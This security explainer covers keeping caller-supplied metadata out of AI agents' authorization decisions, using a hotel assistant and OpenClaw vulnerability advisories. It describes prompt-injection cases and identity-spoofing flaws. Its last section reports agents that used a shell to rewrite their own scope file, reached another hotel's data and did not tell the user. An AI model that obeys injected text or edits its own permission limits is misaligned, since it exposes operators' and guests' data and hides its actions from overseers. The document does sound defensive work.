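# Keeping caller-supplied metadata separate from trusted policy context in AI agent frameworks

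## What an agent runtime decides, and whose data it decides from

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. That software, the agent runtime, assembles the model's input text (the prompt), runs the functions the model selects (the tools) and enforces limits. The operator is the person or organization that deploys the agent and sets its policy. The caller is the user, program or other agent that sends the runtime a request.

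A request usually arrives with caller metadata, which is data the sender can set, such as headers, role labels, session fields and tags. The policy context consists of the facts the runtime needs to decide whether to allow an action: who is really asking, what that person may access, what limits apply, and which rules the operator has set. The two kinds of data can look alike (a field called `role` could belong to either) and often travel in the same request. If a runtime mixes them up, an outsider who can write a header can also change the rules the agent follows.

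### One request from start to finish

Managers at a hotel group use an assistant for bookings, refunds and guest mail. This example is based on the hotel-management system studied in *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026), but the details are invented. One manager runs three hotels, the Harbour, the Station and the Airport. Her entitlement is everything she may access, which is all three hotels. Her scope is the part of that entitlement in force for the current session. This morning she is working at the Harbour, so her scope is that hotel alone. She types, "Refund the deposit on the cancelled booking in my inbox, and answer the guest."

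Her browser sends that sentence with some metadata, including `hotel=harbour` and `role=manager`, and a signed token from the group's login service. The runtime checks the token's signature. If it is valid, the manager becomes the principal, the authenticated person on whose authority any action will run. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authenticating as verifying identity and authorizing as granting a principal access. At this point the runtime has authenticated the manager but has not yet authorized anything.

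The runtime then builds the prompt by combining the operator's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the manager's sentence, notes from earlier sessions and, once the assistant has opened the inbox, the guest's email into one stretch of text. The model reads this and generates more text, some of it in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, such as `issue_refund` with booking 4471, 180 euros and a bank account. The call has no effect until the runtime parses it and runs the tool with credentials it holds. The runtime then adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again.

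*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) writes the model's step as aₜ ~ f(· | p, Tr, M), where the model f samples the next action aₜ given the user's prompt p, the record Tr of earlier actions and their results, and the stored memory M. In the paper, authorization also depends on the state of the outside systems, the set of sources authenticated at that moment, and a graph of who may access what. None of those three is an input to f, so the model picks an action without the facts that determine whether that action is allowed, unless someone pastes them into the prompt, where they can be forged like any other text.

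Authorization should happen after the model emits a tool call and before the call executes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats this moment as the basic unit of analysis. It describes each tool call by the chain of principals behind it, the operation, the target, the argument, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the evidence of provenance. A policy decision point uses facts like these to allow or deny the call, and an enforcement point, which every action must pass through, applies the decision.

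The tool, the booking and the account on that list must come from the model's proposal, but the principal, her scope and the operator's rules must not. If the runtime copies the scope from the `hotel` field, anyone who can send `hotel=airport` can move the session to another hotel. If it copies the role from the `role` field, a receptionist can get the regional director role by entering it there. Checking data types does not help, because it can confirm that an account number is well formed but not that the refund may go to that account.

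### When the user lacks the permission

This problem predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given a compiler a licence to write to any file in its own directory, SYSX, so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. Users could also choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, BILL, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler's licence covered that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

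Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. Barring the compiler from writing outside the user's directory would block users who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Barring it from writing to SYSX would block users who had legitimate access to files there. Barring it from writing to BILL by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and the list would need revising with every new one. The underlying fault, he argues, is that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of whoever invoked it, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. He proposed capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics and receive another from the user for the debugging output.

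In the vocabulary above, the file name was caller metadata. The operating system joined it to a licence the caller had never held.

A confused deputy, then, is a program with authority of its own that someone induces to use it on behalf of a party who lacks that authority. Siu and colleagues give a formal condition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (s, t) ∈ R means that s may access t. An action that reaches a target is a confused-deputy attack when

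(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who began the task. Their example is an employee who asks an assistant for everyone's salaries. She may not read the personnel database, the assistant may, and it obliges. In the hotel group, the manager asks for last month's revenue at a fourth hotel, and the assistant's database account can read every hotel. She need not be malicious, and no hidden text is involved.

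*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) states nearly the same condition but adds that the deputy must exercise the privilege as a consequence of the user's request. The definition is still too broad. When the user ran the compiler, it wrote its statistics, which the user could not do, and nobody objected to that. The definition also covers an agent that writes to an audit log on each request. It identifies every place where the agent acts with more authority than its user has, and the operator must decide which of those places are intended. The safe default is to check each call against the user's permissions and keep a short, written list of exceptions.

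### When the user holds the permission

Checking the user's permissions solves the salary case, but it does nothing about the guest's email, which a stranger wrote and the assistant has just read. Suppose a line in the email tells the assistant to fetch the Airport's guest list and include it in the reply. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model acts for the text's author. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022. The email case is usually called indirect injection, because the attacker never uses the assistant directly. In direct injection, an authenticated user tells the model to disregard the operator's instructions.

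The manager is entitled to the Airport, so (user, target) ∈ R, and Siu and colleagues' confused-deputy condition does not hold. Every permission check passes. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), by Dantuluri and Sundi of the security vendor VotalAI, still calls this situation a confused deputy: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Here the deputy has no more authority than its user, and the attacker gains by choosing how that authority is used.

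Baig and colleagues consider services where the request names a customer account, which they call a tenant, and the service checks that the principal is entitled to access it. When a model supplies the name, an attacker can use one successful injection to reach the rows of every tenant the principal may access, rather than only those of the tenant the user was working in. For the manager, that means three hotels instead of one, and for someone who oversees a large portfolio, it means the whole portfolio. Baig and colleagues call this kind of deputy stochastic because it selects among its permissions by a random process.

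Checking whether an action suits the task won't stop an attacker who picks among options that all suit it. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients for dinner. The recipe page contains a line naming a particular payment card, and the assistant pays with it. They count this as a violation, even though the purchase serves the task, because only the user should pick the card. But their combined definition of security has a clause on instruction sources that holds if the source is authenticated *or* the action serves the task, so the purchase satisfies that clause. Their separate rule on data flows might still stop it if someone had recorded that recipe sites may not supply payment details.

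### Why the model cannot draw the line

The model cannot reliably tell the manager's request from the guest's, because both reach it through one channel. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterized queries prevent this attack because the database handles commands and values differently, so the programmer can keep a value from becoming a command. A language model makes no such distinction and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore calls a model with tools an "inherently confusable deputy".

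Baig and colleagues point out that telling the model to request only the Harbour's data does not solve the problem, because that instruction is more text in the same prompt and has the same standing as the attacker's text. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to rank instructions above data and by marking the data as data. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports a test of 27 models in which flagship models attempted an unauthorized call in 19% of cases on average and cheaper models in 60%. These were attempts in a sandbox, not breaches. One flagship model made no attempts, but as Baig and colleagues observe, passing any number of trials only bounds the failure rate and does not rule out a failure.

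The designs in this literature place the model outside the trust boundary. Mellafe Zuvic treats it as an untrusted parser of text that may come from an attacker. Dantuluri and Sundi propose testing the whole system by assuming that an attacker fully controls the model's output, then asking whether the agent can exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it. The test is deliberately harsher than most real attacks, so that a defence that passes does not depend on which model the operator uses.

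### The property to aim for

Let v stand for the inputs that the runtime has verified and u for everything a caller or an attacker can influence: metadata, message text, retrieved documents and, since it depends on all of those, the model's own output. Let C(v, u) be the policy context that the runtime computes. The strict form of isolation is

C(v, u) = C(v, u′) for every u and u′.

Changing a header, an email or the model's output does not change the facts behind the decision. The verdict may still vary with the proposed action, but the runtime checks a refund of 180 euros and one of 18,000 against the same limits. Mellafe Zuvic extends the rule to indirect routes, so that no part of the policy may come from model output at any stage, including when someone drafts the policy offline or when the runtime refreshes it mid-session.

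A looser form of the requirement lets u remove permissions but not add them. Let A(v) be the set of actions that the verified inputs v permit by themselves, and A(v, u) the set that the runtime permits after it has also read u. The requirement is that A(v, u) ⊆ A(v) for every u. A client program can then ask for a read-only session without anyone having to verify the request. The comparison has to be between sets of permitted actions, not lists of rules, because deleting a prohibition shortens the list but can permit more actions.

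The "may only narrow" requirement prevents the salary case, but it doesn't stop an attacker from choosing which of the manager's hotels the assistant reads. If A(v) covers her whole entitlement, `hotel=harbour` and `hotel=airport` each narrow it to one hotel, so both satisfy the requirement. If the guest's email gets `airport` substituted for `harbour`, the assistant will hand over the Airport's guest list with every permission in order. Over several requests, an attacker can name each hotel in turn and collect all three lists, the same data they could get without narrowing.

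The remedy is to take the restriction to one tenant from a source the attacker's text cannot influence, so that v includes the Harbour before the model reads any mail. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their security goal, which confines a session to the principal's entitlement, does not by itself determine which of her tenants the agent may act for. Even when the session is restricted to the Harbour, the agent still has choices to make within that tenant, and it can send a refund to the wrong bank account.

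Isolating the policy context also does not help if an action happens without being checked against it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They conclude that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request, and that its designers should distrust stored results of earlier checks. If the group takes the Airport away from the manager at noon, a permission that the runtime stored at nine is no longer valid. A tool that opens its own database connection, bypassing the enforcement point, also violates the principle.

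Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to inspect when something goes wrong. Both confused-deputy cases require excess privilege. The salary leak can happen only if the agent can access more than its user can, and the Airport leak only if the session can access more than its task requires. If the session's credential works only for the Harbour, the injected request for the Airport's guests fails however the model interprets the email.

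All of this depends on v being correct, which the runtime cannot establish by isolation. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for authorizing tool calls, has the deployment supply the policy and the labels that record where data came from. It states that its checks cannot make up for a source that someone wrongly trusted. *Agenra* (2026), a language for such policies, lets the agent propose calls but not change policy or issue approvals. It similarly warns that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. The runtime can verify that the hotel's mail tool is genuine, but the text of the email still comes from the guest.

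## Sorting inputs by who can write them

The starting point for separating the two kinds of data is a piece of advice in MITRE's *CWE-807*, one entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses that the US non-profit maintains. It tells developers to identify every input that security decisions use, then ask whether the design could do without the submitted ones. For an agent runtime, this becomes an inventory:

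1. List every field that any authorization decision reads, including fields that only select which rule applies.
2. Trace each field back to everyone who can write it, directly or indirectly.
3. Give the field the trust of its least trusted writer.

Listing inputs by working backward from the authorization code keeps the list short, because that code reads far less data than the agent takes in. It also reveals inputs that are easy to overlook, such as default values.

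The indirect writers take most of the work. If the runtime computes a field f from other fields g₁ to gₙ, then anyone who can write one of those can influence f. With D(f) for the direct writers and W(f) for all of them,

W(f) = D(f) ∪ W(g₁) ∪ … ∪ W(gₙ),

and the trust of f is the minimum of t(w) over every writer w in W(f). A check removes a writer from W(f) only if that writer cannot produce a value that passes. Verifying a signature removes everyone who lacks the signing key. Confirming that a hotel code exists removes nobody, since an attacker can choose a real code.

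It helps to list the possible writers. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists them for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people host themselves and command through chat apps. They are people who message the agent, people who post in a public channel, writers of web pages, documents and emails, developers of add-on skills, anyone who impersonates a legitimate device, and other users of the same installation. The hotel group's list would include guests, receptionists and the companies that supply tools.

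Taking a minimum assumes that the operator can rank these people, and a complete ranking is hard to defend. For example, it is unclear whether a receptionist is more trusted than the company that wrote the payment tool. In most cases, the operator can instead ask whether they would accept the decision if a given writer had picked the value. A receptionist may pick the language of a reply but not her own refund limit. A field that can only remove permissions, like the request for a read-only session, can come from anyone.

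### Ten fields in the hotel assistant

| Field and example | Who can write it | Least trusted writer | What the runtime may use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed token claim: the manager's three hotels | The login service; staff who edit the personnel records behind it | Personnel staff | Identity and entitlement, after checking the signature |
| Forwarded header: a user name that the group's web proxy adds | The proxy; anyone who can bypass it or send a header that it passes on | Any caller | Nothing, until the operator closes both routes |
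| Display name: "Regional Director" | The account holder | The account holder | Screens and logs |
| Session state returned by the client: `hotel=harbour` in a cookie | The runtime at first, then whoever controls the browser | Any caller | Nothing, unless the runtime can detect changes |
| Tool description: the text that comes with a payment tool | The tool's developer; anyone who can publish an update | An outside developer | Helping the model choose a tool |
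| Tool argument: the bank account in `issue_refund` | The model; everyone whose text is in the prompt | A guest | The value to check, never a fact to check it against |
| Retrieved text: the guest's email | Its author | A guest | Material for the model |
| Stored memory: "large refunds need no approval" | The model in earlier sessions; everyone whose text it read then | Any past guest | Material for the model |
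| Operator configuration: the refund limit | The operator's staff; anyone with another way to edit it; anyone who controls a name it refers to | Staff, if the other routes are closed | Limits and rules |
| Model-written summary: "guest's identity confirmed" | The model; the authors of everything it summarized | A guest | Material for the model |

Only the token claim and the operator configuration can be used in a decision more or less as they are. The next section covers forged headers. MITRE recommends keeping session state on the server, or else attaching a message authentication code, a value computed with a secret key that lets the server detect any change. The code proves that the runtime once issued the state, but not that the state is current. A browser can send back last week's cookie with its old permissions, so the code also needs to cover an expiry time and a session number.

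Tool descriptions are easy to trust too much because they look like part of the software. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a design for an agent runtime, lists hidden instructions in a tool's description or metadata as a threat. It is also dangerous for a runtime to skip its approval step because a description calls the tool harmless, since this lets the tool's developer set part of the operator's policy.

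Arguments can cause the same problem. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a flaw in OpenClaw before release 2026.3.22. The permission step relied on hints about a tool's identity from the call's raw input and metadata, so an attacker could give a dangerous tool a false identity to suppress the prompt asking the user to approve it. The runtime should take the tool's identity from its own registry.

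The summary is easy to misjudge because the model writes it in the assistant's own words, so it no longer looks like a stranger's email. It is still only as trustworthy as that email. If the runtime allows a refund when the summary contains "guest's identity confirmed", the guest can try to get that phrase into the summary.

### Three flaws in OpenClaw

The procedure can be tested on OpenClaw's advisories, its published notices of security flaws. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) describes a routing layer that assigns each message to an agent and a session based partly on its source and the user's identity, so data about the sender affects how a message is handled before the model reads it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 35 advisories, across 15 platforms, for the layer that connects the agent to chat services. In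 13 of them, senders could bypass an allowlist because OpenClaw checked an identity field that the platform lets people change.

OpenClaw's `allowFrom` setting lists who may talk to the agent on a channel. On Slack, OpenClaw could match an entry against the sender's display name, according to OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. A user who changed their display name to a listed one could get access meant for someone else. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53823* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 8.6 out of 10. Release 2026.5.3 fixed the flaw.

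This problem becomes visible once the inventory lists the account holder as someone who can change the name. Authorization should use an identifier that the platform assigns and its holder cannot change.

Listing such identifiers isn't enough if the code compares them with the wrong field. GitLab's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* describes an OpenClaw plug-in that treated the sender's display name as an allowlist identifier, so an attacker could bypass the allowlist by using a listed user's ID as a display name. GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026) describes a further problem with Discord names. OpenClaw simplified them before comparing them, so two different names could become identical.

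An attacker can also influence a trusted value less visibly, by controlling a name that the configuration refers to. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, a trade-press report of a researcher's analysis, describes integrations that could check a stable ID on each message but had looked up that ID from a name at startup. An attacker who took the listed name before a restart could get their own ID onto the list. A reviewer who read only the ID comparison would see two stable IDs and approve it. The reviewer also has to check where the stored ID came from, so the table counts people who control such names as writers.

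OpenClaw reserves some tools, including `gateway` and `cron`, for its owner and controls access to them with a field called `senderIsOwner`. GCVE's *GHSA-WPG9-4G4V-F9RC* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' account of a flaw in release 2026.3.1. The code that handled speech in Discord voice channels started the agent without setting the field, and the function it called treated a missing value as true. Someone else in the voice channel could therefore access the owner's tools.

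An attacker did not have to write the value here, because the voice path left the ownership flag unset and the default treated the speaker as the owner. In the second step of the inventory, the reviewer therefore also has to ask what happens when each field is missing on each path into the runtime. The rule is to fail closed, which the maintainers recommend for chat and other non-local paths whenever the sender's ownership is unknown. They also recommend setting the flag explicitly on the voice path and keeping tests with both owner and non-owner speakers. Making the field mandatory would be stricter, since a developer who forgot it would get an error instead of a default.

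The maintainers lowered their rating from high to medium, partly because they design OpenClaw for one trusted operator and advise against sharing it among people who do not trust each other. They still accepted the report as a valid bug because the owner-only policy should apply to every chat-driven path. In the hotel group, receptionists and managers would share one assistant, so that reason for a lower rating would not apply. The trust column depends on the deployment, so an operator cannot just copy the vendor's.

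**A wildcard reused for another question.** In `allowFrom`, an asterisk means that anyone may write to the agent. GCVE's *GHSA-C28G-VH7M-FM7V* (2026) gives three conditions under which releases before 2026.4.21 let such a sender use commands meant for the owner, such as `/config` and `/debug`:

- the channel's plug-in restricted commands to the owner;
- the channel accepted messages from anyone;
- the operator had not listed the owners separately.

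The code then used the asterisk to help decide who owned the commands. The flaw did not by itself grant access to owner-only tools or the host machine.

The least-trusted-writer rule does not catch this because only the operator could change the field, which therefore earns the highest trust in the table. The operator wrote the asterisk to set who could send messages, but the code used it to decide who could issue owner-only commands. The inventory therefore needs another column for the decision each value was written for, and code should use a value only for that decision. OpenClaw's fix follows this principle: it now requires a specific owner identity or an internal administrator permission before accepting an owner-only command.

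### The matching weakness classes

Reviewers can use established names for these errors to explain a finding to people who have never worked on agents. Four classes from the CWE list cover most of the errors found through the inventory.

MITRE defines CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision, as a protection mechanism that relies on the existence or value of an input that an untrusted actor can modify to bypass the protection. One of its examples reads a user's role from a browser cookie, which has the same weakness as the hotel's `role` field. The Slack flaw also fits the definition.

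MITRE's *CWE-639* covers a narrower case, in which the system fails to stop one user from reaching another's data by changing the key that identifies a record. In its example, a program looks up an invoice with a parameterized query but never checks that the user may see that invoice. A receptionist at the Station who submits a Harbour booking number would be exploiting this weakness if the runtime accepted it. The guest's email that steers the manager's assistant to the Airport is not a case of it, because the manager is entitled to the Airport's data.

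In CWE-915, also known as mass assignment, the caller chooses which fields to write as well as their values. MITRE's *Improperly Controlled Modification of Dynamically-Determined Object Attributes* describes software that accepts several fields for an object without properly controlling which ones the caller may change. Suppose the hotel's settings page sends a language and a time zone, and the server copies every submitted field into the session record. A caller can then set `refund_limit` by adding it to the request. GCVE's *CWE-915* identifies fields intended only for internal use as the most at risk.

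MITRE's *CWE-501* defines the weakness as mixing trusted and untrusted data in one data structure or structured message, and warns that programmers will lose track of which data they have validated. GCVE's *CWE-501* lists an OpenClaw case in which the runtime placed the content of incoming wake-up requests in the trusted system part of the prompt. The remedy is to keep caller metadata and policy context in separate types, and to write the authorization function so that it accepts only policy context.

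The classes work better for explaining errors than for searching advisories. None of the three OpenClaw records has any of these four labels. The Slack flaw is labeled CWE-290 (authentication bypass by spoofing), the voice flaw CWE-269 (improper privilege management) and CWE-863 (incorrect authorization), and the wildcard flaw CWE-862 (missing authorization). The labels for the voice and wildcard flaws are reasonable, because no untrusted person modified an input in either case. However, VPN Central reports that an advisory about changeable group names on Zalo, another chat service, uses CWE-807.

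### What the inventory misses

An inventory of inputs goes out of date when the code changes. Suppose the hotel group later adds `auto_approve` to the session record, so that managers needn't confirm small refunds. The old table has no row for it, and if the settings page still copies every submitted field, callers can set the new one from the day it ships. CIRCL's *CWE-915*, from Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, recommends listing the fields that callers may change rather than those they may not. That way, forgetting to update the list leaves a new field closed to callers instead of open.

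That blocks one path to the field, but a developer could still compute `auto_approve` from a display name. A stronger safeguard gives the authorization function a fixed set of declared inputs and fails the build when a developer adds an input without a row in the inventory, though someone still has to fill in the row correctly.

Adding channels or fixing only some of them creates similar gaps. VPN Central reports that OpenClaw had already fixed name matching on Telegram when the researcher found the same mistake in five other integrations, each of which processed its allowlist separately. OSV's *CVE-2026-53857* (2026) dates the fix for Zalo display names to release 2026.5.3, the same release as Slack's, but Discord was not fixed until 2026.5.7, according to *CVE-2026-53849* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). OSV's *CVE-2026-53854* (2026) describes a flaw related to the wildcard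 error. Until release 2026.4.25, senders on internal and web-chat paths could inherit a wildcard from the owner list across channel boundaries. MITRE notes that manual review becomes slower and less effective when security logic is spread through a program. The inventory is much more likely to be complete if the security decisions are first brought into one place.

A list of fields also cannot reveal a check that never runs. In GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026), OpenClaw could accept some Slack button presses and form submissions before completing its sender checks, so an unauthorized workspace member could add text to an active session. This could happen even if every field in the sender check had a trustworthy writer. To find this kind of flaw, the reviewer also has to list the runtime's entry points and follow each one to the enforcement point.

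An agent framework can check a message's sender correctly and still pass other people's text to the model. GitLab's *GHSA-7hrg-5w46-5r2x* (2026) describes this problem in OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.2. When an approved user replied in a Slack thread, OpenClaw gave the model the thread's other messages, including those from people outside the allowlist. Those people could influence what the model proposed without changing any field that the allowlist check read.

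## Building the policy context from verified credentials

The runtime has to build the policy context from the signed token claim and the operator's configuration when a request arrives, before the model reads anything. The procedure has six steps:

1. Verify the credential. For a signed token, check the signature against the login service's published keys, then the expiry time and the service the token names as its audience.
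2. Remove every header in which a client could state an identity, a role or a permission.
3. Derive the principal and her entitlement from the verified credential alone.
4. Write them into an object that no request field, tool argument or agent-writable file can address.
5. Put the caller's metadata in a second object of a different type.
6. Refuse the request if its metadata uses a field name reserved for the first object.

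Removing headers is better than refusing the requests that contain them, because browsers and network equipment add some headers without the user's knowledge. But a legitimate client has no reason to send `refund_limit` in its metadata, so a request that includes it results from either a bug or an attack, and the operator should be notified in both cases.

A common mistake looks like this:

```
# Before: one object, and the caller writes to it last
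claims  = verify(request.token)
context = { user: claims.sub, hotels: claims.hotels, role: claims.role }
context.merge(request.metadata)
run_agent(request.message, context)
```

This code authenticates the manager correctly, but the `merge` line is a mass assignment that lets her browser overwrite the result. Merging in the opposite order protects only the fields in the token, so if the token has no `refund_limit`, the caller's value remains.

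```
# After: two objects, and only one of them can grant anything
claims = verify(request.token)               # an invalid token ends the request
remove(request.headers, IDENTITY_HEADERS)
refuse if any name in request.metadata is RESERVED
hotels = parse_grants(claims.groups)         # a malformed grant ends the request
hotel  = session_store.chosen_hotel(claims.session)
refuse if hotel is not in hotels
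policy = read_only(PolicyContext(claims.sub, hotels, hotel, operator_limits))
caller = CallerMetadata(request.metadata)
run_agent(request.message, policy, caller)
```

The session store holds the hotel that the manager picked on the booking site before the assistant opened her inbox. Her choice is also caller-supplied, but the server checks it against her entitlement, and the guest's email arrives too late to change it.

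The token can also carry the entitlement itself. Baig and colleagues store it as a list of groups, and found that a synthetic list of 200 tenants took 693 bytes and one of 1,000 took 3.9 kB, both below their working limit of 7 kB. But the list can go stale, like any stored permission. A runtime can instead take only the user's identifier from the token and look up her hotels in the operator's database on each request. This gives the caller no more influence, because the lookup key is still a verified value.

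### Identity headers and proxies

In the design by Baig and colleagues, a reverse proxy receives requests on the application's behalf and strips identity headers from every one, so application code that would trust such a header never receives it. This also protects the application if a later developer starts reading the header without knowing who can write it.

Some deployments can't strip everything, because the proxy authenticates the user and passes their name to the runtime in a header. OpenClaw supports this arrangement, and its documentation lists three main conditions. The proxy must be the only route to the gateway (the OpenClaw server that receives requests), the gateway must accept identity headers only from listed proxy addresses, and the proxy must overwrite any identity header from the client instead of appending to it.

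When a proxy appends to a header instead of overwriting it, the client's value remains. For example, `X-Forwarded-For` holds a list of network addresses, and each appending proxy adds to the right-hand end the address from which it received the request. The client may therefore have supplied the left-most entry. OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw in which the gateway used that entry in security decisions, so a client behind a trusted proxy could fake its address.

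Checking the sender's address also fails if the proxy and an attacker's program share a machine, since both connect from the same local address. GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) records that before release 2026.5.18, a local program that could reach the gateway's proxy-facing port could supply the headers meant to come from the proxy. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the gateway rejects such local requests by default. An operator can allow them with the `allowLoopback` setting, which gives every local process that can connect the same level of trust as the proxy.

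In the same proxy mode, callers may declare their own permissions in the `x-openclaw-scopes` header, and the gateway honours the set they declare. The documentation recommends the header for requests that should have less than the default permissions, and also for some plug-in routes that need more than write permission. The second use breaks the rule that caller metadata may only narrow permissions. Operators who follow OpenClaw's checklist will overwrite `x-forwarded-*` headers, but that pattern does not cover `x-openclaw-scopes`. In a shared deployment like the hotel group's, the proxy would also have to remove this header or set it from each user's verified role.

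### A label, a header and a route

In three OpenClaw flaws, the server authenticated the client but then took another fact about the client's authority from the wrong source.

OpenClaw reserves certain provenance fields, which describe where a message came from, for its bridge to a protocol called ACP. GCVE's *GHSA-6XG4-82HV-CP6F* (2026) explains that the guard on those fields in the `chat.send` method identified the bridge by a label that each client declared about itself when it connected. An ordinary authenticated client could declare the bridge's label and then fill in the fields. NVD's *CVE-2026-41299 Detail* classes this as an authorization bypass. The flaw affected releases up to 2026.3.24, and the maintainers fixed it in 2026.3.28 by requiring a verified scope.

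A list of reserved names would not have been enough here, because the bridge legitimately needed to write the fields. Any exception to step 6 is an authorization decision, so the code that grants it has to read the policy context.

The second flaw concerned `senderIsOwner`, the field that an earlier OpenClaw release had treated as true when it was missing. Programs on the same machine could reach the agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw* entry for CVE-2026-44118, this local path accepted ownership information from request headers, so a program that did not belong to the owner could claim that it did. Release 2026.4.22 fixed this by issuing one bearer token for the owner and another for everyone else. (A server accepts a bearer token from whoever holds it.)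 The runtime now sets `senderIsOwner` based only on which token authenticated the request, and no longer sends or trusts the old header.

Some databases describe this flaw backwards. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.22* attributes it to "spoofable server-issued bearer tokens". The same wording appears in OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026) and in OSV's *GHSA-35vf-vw9f-q3cr* (2026), a second advisory that its publisher has withdrawn as a duplicate. The confusion probably began with the title of the maintainers' advisory, which states the repaired behaviour: "MCP loopback owner context is derived from server-issued bearer tokens." A developer who relied on the database summaries might remove the tokens and restore the header. Even with the tokens in place, any local program that can read the owner's token can still act as the owner.

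In the third case, the client's permissions were correct but the server applied the wrong rule to them. Some OpenClaw commands require the scope `operator.approvals` or `operator.admin`. GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026) describes how a client with a lower scope could send a command into a session that had inherited an external delivery route, such as a chat channel. The gateway then checked the command as though it had come from that channel. Corgea's *OpenClaw* entry for the same flaw adds that `operator.write` was enough to resolve approvals and to change plug-ins, configuration and allowlists.

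An earlier advisory, OSV's *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83*, names an OpenClaw function that checks a client's scopes for internal channels. The function's name suggests a possible mechanism: the check may not have applied if the gateway treated a command as external.

Release 2026.5.18 fixed the flaw. Operators who had not yet upgraded were advised to withhold `operator.write` from clients that could deliver commands into such sessions, unless they trusted those clients with administrative effects. More generally, the server should compare the permission a command requires with the scopes of the client that sent it, and the reply's destination should not change that requirement. The delivery route belongs in the inventory because it determined which permission rule applied.

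### Parsing the claims

A valid signature proves that the login service issued a token, but the runtime can still misread what the token grants. Baig and colleagues found two such defects while developing their own parser.

The login service lists a user's permissions as group names of the form `/tenants/<id>/<role>`. The parser checked the tenant ID with the regex `\d`, which in Python matches decimal digits from every Unicode script, and Python's `int()` converts them all to ordinary integers. A group with the ID 12 in Devanagari digits therefore granted access to the same tenant as one with 12 in ASCII digits, although an administrator would see two different groups in the console. Someone who persuaded the administrator to create the Devanagari group as a harmless new one would have gained the ASCII group's access, with a valid signature on the token.

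The repaired parser accepts only the characters 0 to 9 and rejects leading zeros, so each tenant has exactly one spelling. This is stricter than converting different spellings to a common form, the mistake OpenClaw made with Discord names.

The other defect was that the parser skipped malformed grants. Baig and colleagues object that, although skipping a grant only reduces the user's access, the loss looks like an ordinary fault. The manager reports that the Station has disappeared from her list, and support staff investigate the list instead of the token. Baig and colleagues therefore refuse the whole request. In a system whose claims can contain prohibitions, skipping a malformed prohibition would widen the user's access.

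Baig and colleagues also found that refusing every malformed claim locked a real user out of tenants that the account legitimately held. With a single misclick, an administrator can add a user to an intermediate folder in the group tree instead of the group inside it, and the resulting claim names no complete grant. The parser now skips and records that one case and refuses all other malformed claims. The exception is safe because a folder name on its own never grants anything.

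A parser can also return an empty list of tenants. If the program then omits the tenant filter from its database query, a user with no permissions sees every hotel. Baig and colleagues instead insert the condition `1 = 0`, which is never true, so the query returns nothing.

A test on production data rebuilt every user's group claims from the membership records. The parsed scope matched the database entitlement in every case, and the parser refused no valid user. A second test altered claims in seven ways. The parser refused six and skipped the seventh, a folder name, while keeping the valid grant beside it. These results suggest that the parser handles syntax correctly, but if an administrator grants access to the wrong hotel in the correct format, the runtime will enforce that grant.

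### Keeping the scope out of the agent's reach

Step 4 requires an object that the caller cannot address, and the agent counts as a caller here because other people's text can steer it. Baig and colleagues showed the danger by accident when they gave agents a tool with no hotel parameter and kept the permitted hotel in an ordinary file on the same machine. In 56 trials, a user made a plausible request for another hotel's figures. The tool never accepted a call that named another hotel, but in 12 trials the agent used a command shell to change the permitted hotel and ran the tool again. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 of its 13 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in one of 13. In all 12 cases, the agent did not tell the user. Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 configurations never changed the permitted hotel, even in runs where they had a shell.

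Seven of the agents edited the scope file they had been issued, and five created a new one. The first detector looked for an unexpected file path, so it found only those five. Comparing the scope in force at each call with the scope originally issued would find all 12, and the audit log had recorded the data needed for that comparison.

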